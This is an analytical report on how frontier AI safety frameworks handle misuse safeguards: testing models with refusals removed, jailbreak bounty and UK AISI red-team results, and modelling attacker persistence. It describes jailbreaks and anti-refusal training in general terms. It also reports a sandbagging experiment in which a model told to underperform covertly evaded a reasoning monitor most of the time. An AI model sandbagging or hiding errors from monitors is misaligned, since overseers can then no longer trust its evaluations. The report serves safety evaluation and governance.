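Under the code, a developer that relies on safeguards must test whether people can get round them. The safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning, given how the developer releases the model. This is demanding for open-weight models, because refusals that a user can train away would be poor evidence of robustness. The code doesn't set a pass mark. It relaxes the rules on protecting weights for a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public.

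The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance on misuse risk, NIST AI 800-1. The second draft, from January 2025, doesn't set a capability threshold of its own. It advises developers to measure the risk of misuse, have red teams try to get past the safeguards, and manage the risk before release. It also warns that developers have few ways to undo a release of model weights.

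California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them define their own thresholds. Anthropic handles these legal duties in separate documents, so breaching its Responsible Scaling Policy wouldn't necessarily break the law.

| Rules | Is capability judged with or without safeguards? | What proof must show that safeguards hold? | Is there a different rule for open weights? |
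|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Without, using a version that almost never refuses | Tests of each safeguard against a pass mark that OpenAI chooses | Same thresholds, but tests can include fine-tuning |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Without, by definition, but with no explicit rule on refusals during tests | An assessment of the remaining risk, plus a safety case at a Critical Capability Level | An exception to the security rules if benefits outweigh risks |
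| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | By ability, with no explicit rule on refusals during tests | Classifiers at least as robust as an earlier generation, and published Risk Reports | None |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Mainly by capability, with the option of adding propensities | Tests of whether people can get round the safeguards | Same duties, applied according to how the developer releases the model |
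| NIST AI 800-1, second draft (January 2025) | No threshold of its own | Red-teaming | A warning that release is hard to undo |

### Where the wording leaves room

For known weapons, Anthropic recommends "restrictions on model behavior, and/or measures for quickly detecting" misuse. Under this wording, a developer could rely on refusals and classifiers, on monitoring, or on both. Quick detection is a much weaker substitute for a refusal when the harm is hard to reverse. Anthropic's own plan includes both, so the wording matters more for other developers that follow the recommendation.

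OpenAI's framework has a larger gap at the Critical level, because all of its example safeguards are for the High threshold. For Critical, OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, after warning that Astra might have reached Critical in cybersecurity.

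OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for tighter controls. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the changes covered monitoring, alignment and containment during development. OpenAI extended automated monitoring to more of its models' work with software tools, which uses an estimated 20% more computing power for the monitored activity. These measures wouldn't stop a customer who had found a jailbreak.

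OpenAI later judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. That judgment may have been correct, but the 2025 framework has no standard for Critical models that an outsider could use to check it.

OpenAI can also lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI could therefore stop requiring a refusal it had considered necessary, even though neither the model nor its users had changed.

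At all three companies, insiders decide what the vague terms mean. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" and acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

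## How models are tested with their refusals removed

OpenAI's rules call for tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses. Most outside testers don't have such a version, so they need another way to handle the questions a model declines. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), which compared ways of measuring how persuasive 15 models are, found no common protocol for handling refusals.

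### What testers do with a refusal

Testers who want to estimate what a model could do if it never refused have several methods, and each has its own error:

| Method | What can go wrong | Error in estimating full capability |
|---|---|---|
| Test a helpful-only version | It may still refuse sometimes, or the extra training may have weakened it | Usually too low |
| Switch off the classifiers | The model's trained refusals remain | Too low |
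| Use a jailbreak, or ask repeatedly until the model answers | The jailbreak can make the answers worse | Usually too low |
| Ask harmless proxy questions | They may leave out the hardest steps, or the most dangerous ones | Either direction |
| Drop the refused questions | The remaining questions may be easier or harder than the refused ones | Either direction |
| Count refusals as correct answers | The model may not have known the answers | Too high |

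Counting refusals as successes gives the invented model a score of 80%, higher than the 70% of tasks its helpful-only version solves. If the developer then trained the model to refuse 95 of the 100 tasks, the same method would give it at least 95%, although its ability would be unchanged.

Proxy questions, such as why a common laboratory procedure failed, avoid most refusals because they test related knowledge without asking for anything harmful. But a model that can spot the mistake in a written procedure may not be able to guide a novice through a real one, in which case the proxy score would be too high. Proxy scores also don't measure whether a model would help with a harmful request. According to *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, knowledge scores alone overstate risk because a model may know hazardous facts but refuse to share them, while refusal scores alone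 understate it because a model that refuses most requests may still give usable help on the few it answers. FUSE therefore reports the measures separately, which seems better than adding quantities that have no common unit.

Proxies are also becoming less reliable at avoiding refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers four biology tests that OpenAI uses for its High threshold. Astra declined some of the questions, so OpenAI published one score that counts refusals as wrong and another that counts them as right:

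| Test | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals count as right | OpenAI's indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in virology | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Only the result on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that rarely appears in print, depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions, so the two scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or partial answers, and six mistakes. Astra would have needed to get 10 of those 16 right to reach the threshold. It would have got about four by guessing among the four options, and about 14 by answering as accurately as it did on the other 44 questions. Astra probably knows enough to pass, unless those 16 questions were much harder than the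 rest.

OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in its adjusted scores to safety training, because Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests. Counting refusals as correct is a cautious way to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it doesn't track progress well from one model to the next.

### The gpt-oss study

In a study OpenAI published on 5 August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final copy of gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two models in the gpt-oss release.

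Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with expertise, a seven-figure computing budget, strong training infrastructure and the ability to collect specialist data. This attacker could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on a finished one. Few real attackers would have the internal OpenAI methods that the study used.

Wallace and colleagues retrained the model in two ways, both relying mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One of them, anti-refusal training, rewarded compliance. With a little tuning, it brought refusals close to 0% while the model kept its general ability.

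The other kind of retraining was meant to make the model better at dangerous subjects. For biology, the model practised on specialist questions and learned to use a web browser better. For cybersecurity, it practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver exploits a flaw in a computer system to find hidden text.

#### Biology

Refusals had a large effect on only one of OpenAI's biology tests, which asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. On that test, the released model scored 0.0 because it refused, while the retrained model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%.

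Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the retrained model's improvement in biology to the removal of its refusals and its use of a browser. The model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built extra training data for that skill.

OpenAI also used anti-refusal training to check a different safeguard. It had roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's original training, hoping the model would know less. To see whether this had worked, OpenAI removed the refusals from o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. The two scored about the same in biology, so the reduction apparently made little difference. If both models had kept their refusals, a difference in how often they refused could have looked like a difference in knowledge.

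#### Cybersecurity

The released gpt-oss refused none of the cybersecurity tests, so the retraining had no refusals to remove. Subject training raised its score on professional-level puzzles slightly, but within the margin of error. No model succeeded without hints in simulated networks, where a model has to chain several steps together. The retrained model failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach.

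Wallace and colleagues also tried other ways to raise the score, including showing the model successful solutions and having it choose the best of several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points. They estimated that an attacker who kept retrying would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts could be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker who had to stay unnoticed on a live system.

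#### The comparison and the conclusion

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss did no better overall than a helpful-only o3, and OpenAI based its inability argument on this comparison. For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with the ordinary o3, because o3 refused only 0.7% of the time. Every version of gpt-oss scored lower.

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, though often by small margins. When the released version was run without a browser, at least one rival performed at or near its level on most of the tests. But Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rivals, and on the test that models refused, they used jailbreaks and repeated requests to get the rivals to answer. This probably understated the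 rivals' abilities and so exaggerated how much gpt-oss added.

They concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability that was already public, without substantially advancing the frontier. Like Bengio and colleagues, they warned that small additions can build up over a series of releases.

Others might be able to get more capability out of gpt-oss than this study did. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small, their supporting software was basic, and further training on the biology data OpenAI had left out might help an attacker.

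The capability levels in the study are out of date. When the study appeared, OpenAI already treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, and Astra has since reached Critical in cybersecurity. The comparison with o3 therefore doesn't show what attackers can do with the open-weight models of late 2026, though the method would still work on them.

### What CAISI left switched on

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, is a much more recent test of an open-weight model, but CAISI removed fewer safeguards than Wallace and colleagues did. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and accessed the American models through cloud services. When it measured capability, it used versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards off. Every model it tested kept its trained refusals.

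CAISI measured safeguards in separate runs, in which the closed models had the same protections as their public versions and GLM-5.2 had no added filter. Readers therefore can't combine the two sets of results to work out what an ordinary customer of Opus 4.8 could achieve.

On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7%, Opus 4.8 38.1% and GLM-5.2 21.4%. Trained refusals probably didn't lower GLM-5.2's score much, because in the safeguard runs it refused none of the 10 ExploitBench tasks it received. If refusals lowered the closed models' scores, GLM-5.2 is further behind them than the results suggest.

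There is even less evidence about tasks that GLM-5.2 does refuse. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, so CAISI couldn't learn how well the model would carry them out with its refusals removed. In biology, CAISI measured how often models answered sensitive questions and how much relevant detail they gave, but not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models, which shows that it was more willing to answer, but not how useful its answers would be to someone trying to make a weapon.

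CAISI also tried public jailbreaks, which often reduced the detail in GLM-5.2's answers. A tester who used jailbreaks instead of a helpful-only version could mistake that loss of detail for a lack of knowledge. CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound because they cover only misuse through prompting.

CAISI could have filled much of this gap by running the same tests on a copy of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. Judging by gpt-oss, this would have changed the results little on the exploit tasks, where the model already complied, but possibly a great deal on the biology questions it refused.

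### Whether a helpful-only model shows everything

Anthropic's 2026 system cards show why a developer would make such a model. In one test, a model tries to plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The fully trained Claude Opus 5 refused, which didn't show whether it could do the task. Anthropic found that the helpful-only version was well below the ability needed to run such an operation by itself. For Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version was more capable on this test than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

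Testing models only with safeguards on can also miss gains in their underlying ability. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests when both ran without safeguards, but comparable when both ran with them.

"Helpful-only" and "without safeguards" don't always mean that a model never refuses. Anthropic describes the helpful-only Opus 5.5 as having "reduced" safety training. The Mythos 5.1 snapshot still refused occasionally. It also came from earlier in training, so it may have been less capable than the model Anthropic released. Switching off only the classifiers, as in CAISI's configuration, leaves even more refusals in place. If a test is described as having no guardrails, readers need to know whether this refers to the classifiers, the trained refusals or both.

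Testers can look for remaining refusals in the capability tests themselves. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of one such check. Anthropic drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, some of them from a helpful-only snapshot, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade each for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. A sample of that size could miss refusals that were common on one small test, if that test supplied only a few of the transcripts. The grader was also a Claude model, so it could share blind spots with the model it was grading.

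Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to catch than a refusal because the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably. Because Astra was told to sandbag, this experiment isn't evidence that it did so in OpenAI's other tests, but counting refusals wouldn't reveal sandbagging if it had occurred.

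#### Side effects of the training

Training a model not to refuse can also change its scores for reasons unrelated to refusals. When testing against its Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI ran the ordinary Astra and a helpful-only version on several prediction tasks. On a task about how mutations affect a human protein, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40. On a task about which animal cells certain coronaviruses can enter, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary one 0.42. Both versions were well below OpenAI's indicative thresholds of 0.60 and 0.75.

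Differences this small may be chance. For the protein task, OpenAI put the higher result in its table. Taking the higher of two noisy scores tends to overestimate ability slightly, but this is safer than underestimating it when judging whether a model has crossed a threshold. Evaluators therefore have a reason to test the ordinary version even when a helpful-only one exists.

Removing refusals may also change a model's character. OpenAI studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly more widely, by rewarding o3-mini for giving wrong information or insecure code. The broader misbehaviour was strongest in a helpful-only version. This suggests that a helpful-only model may respond differently to further training, so a developer shouldn't assume that it behaves like the released model in tests of honesty or obedience. The experiment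 doesn't show that anti-refusal training causes misalignment, because OpenAI was also rewarding bad answers.

These changes could affect capability tests too. A model trained to go along with every request might also go along with a novice's mistaken plan instead of correcting it, and so help less than a jailbroken ordinary model would. Testers could check for this by including tasks in which the user starts from a false assumption.

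### Who gets to test without refusals

Outside evaluators need the developer to give them a helpful-only version of a closed model. SecureBio received a helpful-only version of Astra, along with an ordinary pre-release version and two versions with safeguards. It tested capability with OpenAI's production classifiers off. On a test of reproducing published biological AI models, the helpful-only Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

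Even with that access, not all of SecureBio's results come from the unrestricted model. Its headline scores on biology questions, such as 57.8% on a virology test, come from the ordinary pre-release version and leave out the questions that version refused. On another SecureBio test, Astra scored 61.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.6%. If Astra declined more of the questions it could have answered, the scoring could explain some of that apparent drop.

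Other evaluators get less access. CAISI tested closed models with their system-level safeguards off but had no helpful-only versions, and SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model kept refusing. Evaluators may also test a different model from the one customers get. The blogger thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, an early version of the model behind its November release. That version was stronger at AI research than the released one. If the tested and released versions differ, testing the stronger one is safer for a worst-case estimate.

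Evaluators can remove an open-weight model's refusals themselves or use one of the modified copies already in circulation. They may therefore be able to test an open-weight model more thoroughly than a closed one, if they can afford it. Training a model not to refuse costs less than training it further in the subject being tested. Few outsiders could match the subject training that Wallace and colleagues did with a seven-figure budget and OpenAI's own methods.

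Giving evaluators their own helpful-only copies would also increase the risk of theft. Wallace and colleagues described their training only in general terms and kept the retrained weights private. This made misuse harder, but outsiders can't rerun the tests on the same model.

A developer can lower the risk of sharing a model without refusals by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting approved evaluators send tasks to the model. An evaluator's login could still be stolen or leaked, so the developer would need to restrict and monitor those accounts closely. The evaluators would also depend on the developer for enough time with the model. UK AISI had only a limited period to test how well people could monitor Astra, and it couldn't complete the tests of Astra acting as an agent.

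## How much work it takes to get past refusals on closed models

A helpful-only model shows what an attacker could do after getting past every refusal. Testers have reported that getting past refusals on closed models takes anywhere from ten minutes to 100 hours. Their reports support the claim that refusals and classifiers make attacks harder, though how much harder varies widely by model and subject. The reports don't show that any of these safeguards is unbreakable.

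### Anthropic's bounty programmes

Anthropic pays outsiders to attack its classifiers and report what works. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the first version, which the company described in 2025, according to the blogger Willison, who quotes Anthropic. The reward was up to $15,000, and success meant getting detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that attackers in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against that generation.

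Cunningham and colleagues later tested four systems, the last of them the one that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, with eight weapons questions and rewards of up to $35,000. The table counts an attack as high-risk if it worked on at least six of the eight:

| System | Queries by testers | High-risk attacks | High-risk attacks per 100,000 queries | Attacks that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
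| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | Four, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | One, after 100 hours |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None |
| A probe inside the model, backed by a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | None |

The last row is the basis for Anthropic's January 2026 statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. That statement depends on a strict definition of universal, which requires a jailbreak to work on all eight questions. The one high-risk attack took 30 hours to find and worked on most of the questions, so it would count as universal in the usual sense.

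The evidence that the newest system is harder to break than the oldest is also weaker than the table suggests. At the oldest system's rate, testers would have found three or four high-risk attacks in 198,000 queries. They found one, and a result that low would happen by chance about one time in nine. During the programme, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with marking criteria, and paid less for attacks that worked on only a few questions. The samples and criteria should have helped testers, but the lower payments may have discouraged some from reporting partial successes.

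Nobody in the bounty programme got past the system with two classifiers on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, using substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues mention no such success against the version with the probe.

### What the UK AI Security Institute found

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, and the jailbroken systems gave prohibited information roughly as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

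The time experts need to get past refusals has risen for some models. One expert needed 10 minutes to get past a leading model's refusals on biological misuse, because a publicly known weakness still worked. A second leading model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

The roughly 40-fold increase doesn't mean that newer models are generally harder to break. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). UK AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much developers invest in building and testing their defences. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models.

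In cybersecurity, the jailbreak times reported in 2026 have been short. UK AISI took six hours in April to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder, it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from testing the final version. The public version may therefore have been stronger than the one UK AISI jailbroke.

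Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 followed in June. UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single replies within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days, according to Anthropic's model card, as cited in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Within days of the release, US officials also heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model, which led to the export-control order. The time an attack takes doesn't establish how severe it is. Anthropic called the reported jailbreak potentially narrow and non-universal, while the administration stressed that a highly credible partner had reported it.

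OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a much larger testing effort, in which OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours (about 80 years on one chip) searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test when using the best jailbreak, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without one. With blocking on, the jailbreak's success rate was 10.0%, and after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards it was 0%.

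New attacks still worked. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its own testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours, and some worked on long tasks such as developing exploits. OpenAI worked to fix the ones UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI's launch posts for Astra give refusal rates but not how many hours it takes to get past the refusals. OpenAI describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, the refusal rate was 91.5% for Astra and 59% for Sol. If every prompt were an independent try, an attacker would need about 12 tries on average to get an answer from Astra and two or three from Sol. That is a real improvement in the model's own refusals, but 12 tries is not many. An attacker would also have to get past the classifiers, which these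 figures leave out.

It is hard to say whether closed models are getting harder to break overall. The increase from 10 minutes to seven hours was for biology in 2024 and 2025, while the 2026 results of a few hours are mostly for cybersecurity, so they don't form one trend. CNAS thinks the balance moved back towards attackers in 2026, after UK AISI developed a stronger automated way of finding jailbreaks in February. So defences could have improved even if the time needed to break them stayed the same or fell.

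### Why the hours are hard to compare

Anthropic's 1,700 hours and OpenAI's six measure different things, so they don't show that Claude is hundreds of times harder to break. The 1,700 hours are the combined time of all the testers, nearly all of which produced no serious attack, while the six hours are the time UK AISI took to succeed. The closest equivalent in Anthropic's results is the 30 hours behind the one high-risk attack. That figure is the tester's own estimate, whereas Cunningham and colleagues worked out the 1,700-hour total from server logs.

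The tests also differed in almost every other respect:

| Model | Who tested it | Subject | What the testers were trying to get | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, January 2026 | Bounty participants with sample questions and marking criteria | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | At least half the detail of an unguarded model, on all eight questions | No success in about 1,736 combined hours |
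| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | UK AISI's specialists | Cybersecurity | Compliance with every malicious request supplied by OpenAI | Six hours |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | UK AISI's specialists | Not specified by CNAS | Single replies, then agent tasks | Hours, then days |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | UK AISI's specialists, with inside information about the safeguards | Cybersecurity | A universal jailbreak, in some cases for long agent tasks | Often within hours |

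Access probably makes the largest difference. In the GPT-5.6 tests, UK AISI could read the reasoning of the model that monitors for misuse, see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and learn immediately which requests the classifiers had flagged. Real attackers get none of this. For earlier tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI also gave UK AISI prototypes and helpful-only models, and switched off some safeguards so that testers could attack the others separately. This access helps developers find weaknesses quickly, but an outsider with the same skill would probably need longer than UK AISI did.

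The work needed also depends on the subject. In a talk summarised in *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at UK AISI, said it took about five hours to get past refusals on biological misuse and 10 minutes on other harmful content. Developers have put more work into biology, and UK AISI suggests that subjects with fewer legitimate uses may be easier to defend. OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 also did better in biology, where it caught 94.8% of the high-risk cases in a difficult test set, compared with 80.6% in cybersecurity. Anthropic's long hours on weapons questions and UK AISI's short ones on hacking may therefore reflect the subject as much as the company.

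Successful jailbreaks can also differ greatly in the quality of the answers they produce. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, its score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. The automated jailbreak for GPT-5.6 reduced the model's ability by almost nothing. An attacker would get much more from a jailbreak that preserves ability, even if both kinds took the same number of hours to find.

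Counting attempts instead of hours doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic's testers made about 114 attempts an hour, or one every 32 seconds, so many of the attempts were probably automated or small variations on one another. Repeated failures of nearly the same prompt are much weaker evidence of robustness than the same number of failures with different ideas.

### Why a low failure rate can still mean high risk

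Suppose 0.1% of attempts to get past a model's safeguards succeed. Somebody who tries once will almost certainly fail, but if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each attempt has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past a safeguard, the chance of at least one success reaches 50% at 693 attempts, 63% at 1,000 and 95% at about 3,000. At the average pace of Anthropic's testers, 1,000 attempts would take about nine hours. Such a safeguard can therefore stop nearly every casual user and still fail against a persistent one within a day or two.

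Real attempts are not independent, which can greatly change how many attackers succeed. Suppose one attacker in 100 has an approach that works on 10% of attempts, and the other 99 have nothing that works. If they all try equally often, the average success rate is still 0.1%. But after 1,000 attempts each, only 1% of the attackers have succeeded, instead of the 63% expected if every attempt had an independent 0.1% chance. The skilled attacker almost certainly succeeded within the first 50 attempts. An assessor therefore needs to know whether the successes came from many people or a few, as well as the average rate.

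Anthropic's programme may have been closer to the second case. Testers found one high-risk attack in 198,000 attempts, but the person who found it reported 30 hours of work, or about 3,400 attempts at the average pace. That person may have been unusually skilled or just lucky, and an assessor can't tell which from one success.

The work also depends on how many successes an attacker needs. For known pathogens, OpenAI is less concerned about a single answer that gets past one layer, because it thinks an attacker would probably need repeated help tailored to problems at several steps. If someone needs 20 answers and has to find a new way past the safeguards for each, a success rate of 0.1% means about 20,000 attempts on average. With a universal jailbreak, they need to succeed only once to ask all 20 questions. This is the main reason testers concentrate on universal jailbreaks.

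### How bans and monitoring change the sum

Banning accounts limits how many attempts an attacker gets, though it doesn't make any single attempt less likely to succeed. If a developer closes an account after 20 attempts, the chance of success per account falls from 63% over 1,000 attempts to about 2%. The attacker would need 50 accounts to get back to 1,000 attempts, which is easy if opening one takes only an email address and difficult if each needs a verified identity.

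The ban is much less effective against a skilled attacker whose approach works 10% of the time, because that person has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts.

OpenAI usually gives an organisation seven days after a warning before cutting off its access to GPT-5. Someone working at the pace of Anthropic's testers could make far more than 1,000 attempts in that time. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI doesn't publish a fixed number of attempts that triggers a response. It describes responses including extra monitoring, stricter blocking, suspension and bans, with thresholds that vary by product.

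The published testing hours leave out some of the obstacles that ordinary customers could face. OpenAI switched off some of its enforcement for UK AISI's biology tests. Anthropic counted attempts only from testers whose requests the classifiers had refused more than 5% of the time. Those testers could continue after many refusals, whereas an ordinary customer might have lost their account.

Monitoring can also catch an attacker after a jailbreak has worked. If an attacker with a universal jailbreak needs 20 answers, and each answer carries a 10% chance that the developer notices and closes the account, the attacker gets all 20 only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Monitoring and the ban after 20 failed attempts together reduce the chance of full success from 63% to about 1 in 400 per account.

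That figure assumes that the monitor's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. If the same disguised request can get past both, the chance of being noticed could be far below 10% per answer. A ban can also come too late, since the attacker keeps any answers they have already read.

AISI expects more people to try to evade a model's safeguards after release, and limits on each account work less well against many attackers. If 100 attackers each make 20 attempts, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one attacker succeeds is 86%. If each then faces the same monitoring, the chance that at least one collects all 20 answers is about 21%.

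## Whether that work stops the people who would do harm

The time expert testers spend getting past refusals matters for misuse risk only if similar obstacles change what attackers do. A fraudster may give up after an evening, but someone prepared to spend a year on a weapon may see a week of failed jailbreaks as a minor delay.

### From testers' hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which researchers at UK AISI, Redwood Research and elsewhere published in May 2025, shows how a developer could combine testers' hours with estimates of how long attackers persist and how much the model helps them. Its example is an invented developer whose model, without safeguards, could give novices real help with one kind of large-scale harm. The developer can't argue that the model is unable to help, so it sets a limit on expected harm, such as a number of deaths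 a year, and tries to show that the model with its safeguards stays below that limit.

A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt means more than two weeks of work towards the harm. The developer then takes these steps:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. Paid testers try to get answers to those requests from the safeguarded model. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the helpful-only version gives.
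3. The developer works out how much time testers need to get a given number of answers.
4. Experts estimate a novice's chance of success after a given number of days, both without the model and with the helpful-only version.
5. The developer adds the time from step 3 to the estimate for the helpful-only version, which gives the chance of success with the safeguarded model.
6. Experts estimate how long novices will keep going, how many try each year and how much damage a success does.

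During step 2 the developer doesn't ban testers' accounts, because constant bans would interrupt their search for jailbreaks. Instead, it tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their total. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

The fifth step contains the main idea. Suppose a novice can use *Q* answers a day and needs *r* answers to reach some point in the project. With the helpful-only version, that takes *r*/*Q* days. If getting *r* answers past the safeguards takes a further *E*(*r*) days, the novice reaches the same point after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days. Let *F*(*t*) be the chance of success after *t* days with the helpful-only version, and *S*(*t*) the chance with the safeguarded one. Then:

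*S*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *F*(*r*/*Q*)

For example, a novice who needs 100 answers and uses five a day takes 20 days with the helpful-only version. If those answers give a 10% chance of success and the safeguards add 40 days, the novice has the same 10% chance after 60 days. If half of all novices would keep going for 20 days but only one in ten would keep going for 60, the safeguards cut the number who get all 100 answers by 80%. If every novice would keep going for three months, they would all still get the answers, but 40 days later.

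To get expected harm per year, the developer averages the chance of success over how long different novices keep going, *f*(*t*), and multiplies by the number of attempts a year, *a*, and the average damage from a success, *D*:

*a* × *D* × ∫ *S*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The uplift is this figure minus the same figure for novices working without the model. (The published equation for the second figure uses the helpful-only curve, apparently by mistake.)

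The developer keeps testing after release and promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is heading above the limit. To check whether a month is quick enough, the developer simulates a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With the example values in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, the risk takes three months to cross the limit, because novices need a long time to use the answers. The argument wouldn't work for an attack that needs only a few answers or takes only a few days.

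### Which inputs are guesses

Only one input comes from testing the safeguards, and even that one includes some expert judgment:

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Tests, extended beyond the hours tested, with an expert adjustment for illegal methods that testers can't use |
| Chance of success with the helpful-only version | Expert judgment, informed by capability tests |
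| Answers a novice can use per day | Expert judgment, informed by capability tests |
| Chance of success without the model | Expert judgment |
| How long novices keep going | Expert judgment |
| Attempts per year | Expert judgment |
| Damage from a success | Expert judgment |

If experts overestimate the number of attempts tenfold, the estimated harm is ten times too high and the developer may needlessly hold back a safe model. But the share of the uplift that the safeguards remove stays the same, because the number of attempts multiplies the harm with and without safeguards equally. An assessor who only wants to know how much credit refusals deserve therefore needs to know how long attackers persist, but doesn't need to know how many there are if they are alike.

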